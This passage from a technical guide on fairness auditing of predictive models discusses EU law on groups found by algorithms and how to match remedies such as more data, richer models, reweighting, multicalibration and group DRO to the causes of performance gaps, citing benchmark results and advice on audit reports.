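Many learned groups, such as the chest X-ray group associated with a high body mass index, match no protected characteristic. In 2014, the Court of Justice held that EU law contains no general ban on workplace discrimination because of obesity, although obesity can count as a disability if it limits someone's working life over the long term. People who recently moved house or have irregular incomes would usually have even less protection. To make a case for indirect discrimination, they would have to show that their group overlaps enough with a protected one, such as women or an ethnic minority.

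Some European provisions are broader. Holstege and colleagues mention Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, under which everyone is equal before the law. Article 21 prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, and the European Convention on Human Rights includes "other status" in its list. These provisions mainly bind public authorities, so they are more useful against a government agency like the one in the Dutch audit than against a bank.

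*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) argues that the law should protect groups created by algorithms even if they do not correspond to traditionally protected groups. Examples include dog owners, sad teenagers, and people grouped by how they scroll through a web page. Traditional law often protects characteristics that people cannot change. Wachter argues that membership in algorithmic groups is just as unchangeable in practice, because people do not know that they belong to them, cannot understand the criteria, or find that the criteria keep shifting. Wachter proposes testing whether people control the criteria and can still pursue important goals in life.

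This test would not protect every group on which a model performs badly. A published membership rule based on a few familiar features makes a group easier to understand, and members can sometimes change those features. Someone denied a loan because the model ignores their address could ask the lender to consider it. But a person with seasonal income cannot easily change jobs for a credit model, and someone who doesn't know about the rule cannot object to it. Wachter's argument is strongest for such people when many lenders use similar models, because they may then be unable to borrow elsewhere.

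## What to do when the audit finds a gap

The right remedy depends on why the model does worse for one group. A fix for one cause can be useless or harmful when the gap has a different cause, so *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) recommends investigating the possible causes before changing the model for particular groups.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The checks described earlier, such as learning curves and relative regret, help to tell the causes apart.

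| Main cause | Remedy | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people from the group in the training data | More data from that group | A more complex model |
| A model too simple to represent both mechanisms | A richer model that uses the feature marking the groups | More data of the same kind |
| No recorded feature that marks the groups | Recording such a feature | A richer model with the old inputs |
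| Outcomes recorded wrongly for one group | Corrected outcomes or a different outcome | Any model trained on the old outcomes |
| Outcomes that nobody can predict better | A change in how people use the predictions | Retraining |

**More data.** Chen and colleagues predicted ratings from the text of book reviews, with a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They estimated that adding more reviews of books by women, the less represented group, might eliminate the gap.

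New data should go to the group that benefits most, even if that group is already as large as the others. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photos. The networks did worse for men when the training data had equal numbers of men and women. Raising the share of men to 80% reduced the gap by 3.4 percentage points and slightly improved overall accuracy.

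Developers can also reduce variance without new data by averaging several models. Averaging 20 networks trained from different random starting points raised accuracy in the same task by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 points for women. Averaging would not help in the 80/20 example, where Y equals X for most people and −X for the rest, because every fitted line would have a slope of about 0.6.

One option is to use a richer model. If a recorded feature Z equals 1 for the minority in that example and 0 for everyone else, a linear model needs only the product ZX as an extra input to learn Y = X − 2ZX, which is correct for everyone. Tree-based models can find such combinations without the added input.

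**New features.** When the search finds different mechanisms but no membership rule works, the auditor can look for clues to what is missing among the people with the largest errors. Chen and colleagues did something similar with intensive care notes and found that the error rate in predicting death among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which suggests looking for more information about cancer patients first. They advise estimating how much a new feature would help before collecting it for everyone. For example, a lender could ask a few hundred past borrowers whether their work was seasonal and check whether the answers improve predictions of repayment.

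**Corrected outcomes.** Developers should correct any mislabeled outcomes before they add group membership or switch to a richer model, since either change could help the model learn the mistakes. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabeled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained models on medical images with these labels, and tested them against the correct labels. When the images gave little indication of who belonged to the group, performance did not drop significantly, because the models could learn from the other group's correct labels. The easier the groups were to distinguish, the more performance dropped for the mislabeled group.

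A gap may come from **irreducible noise**, meaning that one group's outcomes are harder to predict even for the best possible model. Closing the gap without new information then means making some people's predictions worse than they need to be. Chen and colleagues prove this for the common error measures. The organization can still change how it uses the predictions, for example by having a person review uncertain cases or by not acting on small differences in the score.

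### The retraining experiment

Liu and colleagues used their earlier simulation of 10,000 people to test whether learned groups could help train a better model. The misleading input was a noisy copy of the outcome for the majority and of the outcome's negative for the minority. The outcome also included the product of three of the stable inputs. Linear regression cannot represent that product, so the misleading input was a useful substitute.

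They then divided people into two groups with the IM algorithm or k-means, and retrained a linear regression, giving each group the same total weight. EIIL, the method based on environment inference, found its own groups and trained its own model. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over ten runs. The last column combines these errors in the original 80/20 proportions.

| Training method | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
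|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.255 | 0.740 | 0.352 |
| Equal weight on the IM groups | 0.403 | 0.423 | 0.407 |
| Equal weight on the k-means groups | 0.231 | 0.847 | 0.354 |
| EIIL | 0.164 | 1.428 | 0.417 |

Balancing the IM groups reduced the gap from 0.485 to 0.020. When the two opposite relations have equal weight, the misleading input no longer helps on average, so the model almost stops using it. Balancing the k-means groups, which mixed the two relations, made the gap larger. EIIL relied more on the misleading input than ordinary regression did.

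The reported errors do not fit the published formula for the outcome. Under that formula, no linear model could bring the average of the two groups' errors below 8. The researchers probably rescaled the outcome. If they gave it a variance of 1 before creating the misleading input, ordinary regression should have errors of about 0.25 and 0.75, close to the reported values. On that scale, predicting the average outcome for everyone would have an error of 1, so EIIL's model would have a larger error for the minority than this constant prediction.

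The balanced model also held up in new populations. When the misleading input had an even stronger negative relation to the outcome, its error was still 0.416, compared with about 0.738 for ordinary regression. In the colored-digit experiment, the color of the test images always contradicted the label. Accuracy was 41% with ordinary training, 61% with EIIL, and 69% after balancing the IM groups.

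Reweighting does not require a membership rule, because the developer uses the learned groups only during training and the finished model treats all new people the same way. It can therefore help a minority that nobody can identify in advance. But if the search sorts people by noise, the developer could end up balancing meaningless groups, so the checks against noise still matter.

### The cost to the majority

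Balancing lowered the minority's error by 43% and raised the majority's by 58%. Since the majority is four times as large, the overall average error rose by 16%.

Equal weights do even more harm in the 80/20 example. Like ROME's robust combination, they lead the model to predict 0 for everyone. The gap disappears because the model no longer predicts anything useful, and the majority's error rises more than sixfold.

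Critics call this leveling down, which means achieving equality by making people worse off. The objection originally concerned strict egalitarians, who judge justice only by equality and would prefer that everyone be equally badly off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, and that enforcing group fairness therefore causes avoidable harm. Claucich and colleagues use the term more broadly, for closing a gap by helping one group at another's expense. They warn that closing a gap this way may violate medicine's duty to do no harm.

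The retraining experiment counts as leveling down only in the broader sense, because the minority gained a lot. Someone who wants to minimize total error would reject the new model, while someone who gives priority to the worst-off would accept it. The case for accepting it is stronger if the largest errors do the most damage. For example, if a decision is safe when the error is below 0.5, balancing brings the minority within the limit without pushing the majority over it.

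It is usually better to ask first whether either group has to accept a larger error. With the outcome rescaled as above, separate regressions could reach an error of about 0.13 in each group, about a third of the error with balancing. This requires knowing which group a new person belongs to, so finding a feature that identifies the groups could help much more than reweighting. Until then, the developer can choose weights between the two extremes. In the 80/20 example, giving the minority 35% of the weight results in a slope of 0.3, with errors of 0.49 for the majority and 1.69 for the minority.

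### Separate models and corrections after training

A separate model for each group works well when a reliable feature identifies the groups and each group has enough data. With too little data, separate models can raise the error in every group, as they did for Chen and colleagues. A single model with a few group-specific terms, such as the ZX term above, needs less data.

A weak membership rule makes separate models risky. Suppose a rule in the 80/20 example places 20% of people in the minority, and 60% of those people actually belong to it. Of the remaining people, 10% are then minority members the rule missed. The best slopes are −0.2 for the people the rule places in the minority and 0.8 for everyone else.

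| | Share of everyone | Error with one model | Error with two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, placed correctly | 72% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Majority, placed in the minority | 8% | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Minority, placed correctly | 12% | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Minority, placed in the majority | 8% | 2.56 | 3.24 |

The overall error falls from 0.64 to 0.48, but the minority members whom the rule misses get even worse predictions than before. A developer who checks only the groups defined by the rule would not notice this. Repeated outcomes, if available, can help find these people.

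Another option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its predictions afterwards. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, does this for many overlapping groups at once:

1. Divide each group into bands of people with similar predictions.
2. Find a band in which the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions in that band by the difference.
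4. Repeat until no such band remains.

If the hospital model predicts an average risk of 15% for a band in which 22% of patients return, the correction adds 7 percentage points. In the 80/20 example with the feature Z, the prediction for someone with X = 1 is 0.6, and the correction raises it to 1 for the majority and lowers it to −1 for the minority. This correction requires dividing the predictions into bands, because the average error over each whole group is zero. Without Z, there is nothing to correct, because the predictions are calibrated for every group that X can define.

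These corrections usually make predictions more accurate. Other methods equalize error rates by randomly changing some predictions for one group. Chen and colleagues consider this unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring illness severity. It would also make little sense when a better model or more data could close the gap.

### Worst-group training

Instead of giving groups equal weight, a developer can train the model to minimize the error of whichever group currently does worst. This is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. ROME's neural version uses a milder form, minimizing

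(1 − α) × average loss + α × loss in the worst learned group.

The researchers set α to 0.05 and found larger values added little. On data about crime in US communities, ROME's best version had an error of 0.0271 in the worst-off group, compared with 0.0285 for an ordinary network that used all the features. On census data, the ordinary network was slightly better, at 0.0046 against 0.0047. As on the law school data, ROME beat the other methods that met the researchers' fairness restrictions.

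Larger comparisons give little reason to expect robust training to help much on tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets. Tree-based models performed well across subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness. They also took less compute to train and were less sensitive to their settings.

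*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), a later study by the same researchers, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks to see what happens when models move to a new population. None consistently beat XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular methods that combine many decision trees. The robust methods tended to narrow the performance gap between the old and new populations by doing worse in the old one. This is close to leveling down in the strict sense, because the new population gained nothing.

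Liu and Cui also conclude that robust optimization has not outperformed basic and tree-based models on tabular data. They attribute this to the methods' unchecked assumptions about the data. An audit could help by identifying which groups need protection.

More recent results are better. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) start with TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict new cases by comparing them with labeled examples. Their method, DR-TFM, clusters the training cases separately for each outcome. To reduce the loss in the worst cluster, it then adjusts 0.016% of the network's parameters, changing how much attention the network gives to each example. GEORGE, an older method, also aims to reduce the loss in the worst cluster but trains its own network.

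| Method | Worst group, five datasets | Average over groups, five datasets | Worst group, income in three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 46.0% | 72.9% | 66.1% |
| TabPFN | 47.9% | 73.8% | 66.8% |
| EIIL | 38.8% | 68.1% | 62.5% |
| GEORGE | 62.9% | 72.7% | 64.7% |
| DR-TFM | 72.6% | 79.3% | 71.1% |

On these accuracy figures, robust training can beat tree-based models by a wide margin. But each group, such as women with high incomes, is defined by both a feature and the outcome. Ordinary models often miss the rarer outcome, so their accuracy is low in any group made up only of people with that outcome. Part of the improvement may therefore come from predicting the rarer outcome more often, which a developer could also do by lowering the decision threshold. The advantage was smaller for income, and in Massachusetts DR-TFM reduced the worst group's accuracy from 77% to 71%.

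Learned sub-populations normally contain people with both outcomes, so these gains may not carry over to them. A developer could sensibly start with a well-tuned tree-based model, then try reweighting or worst-group training if the gap remains. The developer should compare all of these methods on data not used in the search or the training, and report the error in every group, including any whose error rises.

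### What the audit report should contain

A reader should be able to see what the auditor planned, what the auditor found, and how much the finding depends on the choices made. The report should include:

- The specification, with its date and every later change.
- The model version, the period the data cover, and the people missing from them.
- Each group in plain words, with its exact membership rule, size and stability across reruns.
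- The model's performance in each group, the gap with its interval, and the tolerance.
- The lowest error that another model achieved for the group.
- Every search, including those that found nothing or produced groups no rule could identify.
- The same measures for the usual named groups, and the results of the proxy checks.
- The likely cause of the gap, the evidence for it, and what each proposed remedy would cost the other groups.

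Suppose the learned group in the hospital example is patients under 50 with at least three emergency visits in the past year. The summary could state that the model misses 42% of returning patients in this group and 30% elsewhere, give the interval for the gap, and add that the audit has not shown that the gap exceeds the tolerance. This is more useful than stating that "sub-population 2 failed the fairness test."

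Readers need to know about failed searches. If an auditor ran 20 searches and reports only the one that found a gap, readers cannot judge how likely that result was to arise by chance. If no search found a gap, readers also need to know how large a gap the audit could have detected.

### Review and repetition

The developers should check the report for factual errors but should not decide whether the model passed. A statistician from outside the team can rerun the code and compare it with the specification. Someone who knows the field, such as a nurse or loan officer, can often tell whether a group makes sense and whether the recorded outcome means the same thing for everyone. People likely to belong to the group should also have a say, especially in how the report describes them and which remedy they would accept. A named manager should respond in writing, with a deadline for any changes.

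After a remedy, the auditor should measure the original gap again on new data and repeat the search, because the new model may fail different people. The auditor also needs to search again when the organization uses the model in a new place, changes how it records an input, or starts making different decisions with the predictions. Otherwise, a yearly check is a reasonable starting point for a model with serious consequences.

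A model can become much less accurate when it is used on a new population. In the TableShift tasks, a tuned tree-based model lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy in predicting hospital readmissions for patients admitted from a different source, and 34.5 points in predicting students' answers at new schools. The researchers chose tasks with a significant difference in accuracy, so these figures do not show what is typical. Losses tended to be larger where the frequency of the outcome had changed more, which makes that frequency an easy warning sign to monitor between audits.

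However, it would not catch every problem. If the minority in the 80/20 example grew from 20% to 40%, the distribution of outcomes could stay the same while the old model's overall error rose from 0.64 to 1.12, which is worse than using no model. Only comparing predictions with new outcomes would reveal this.
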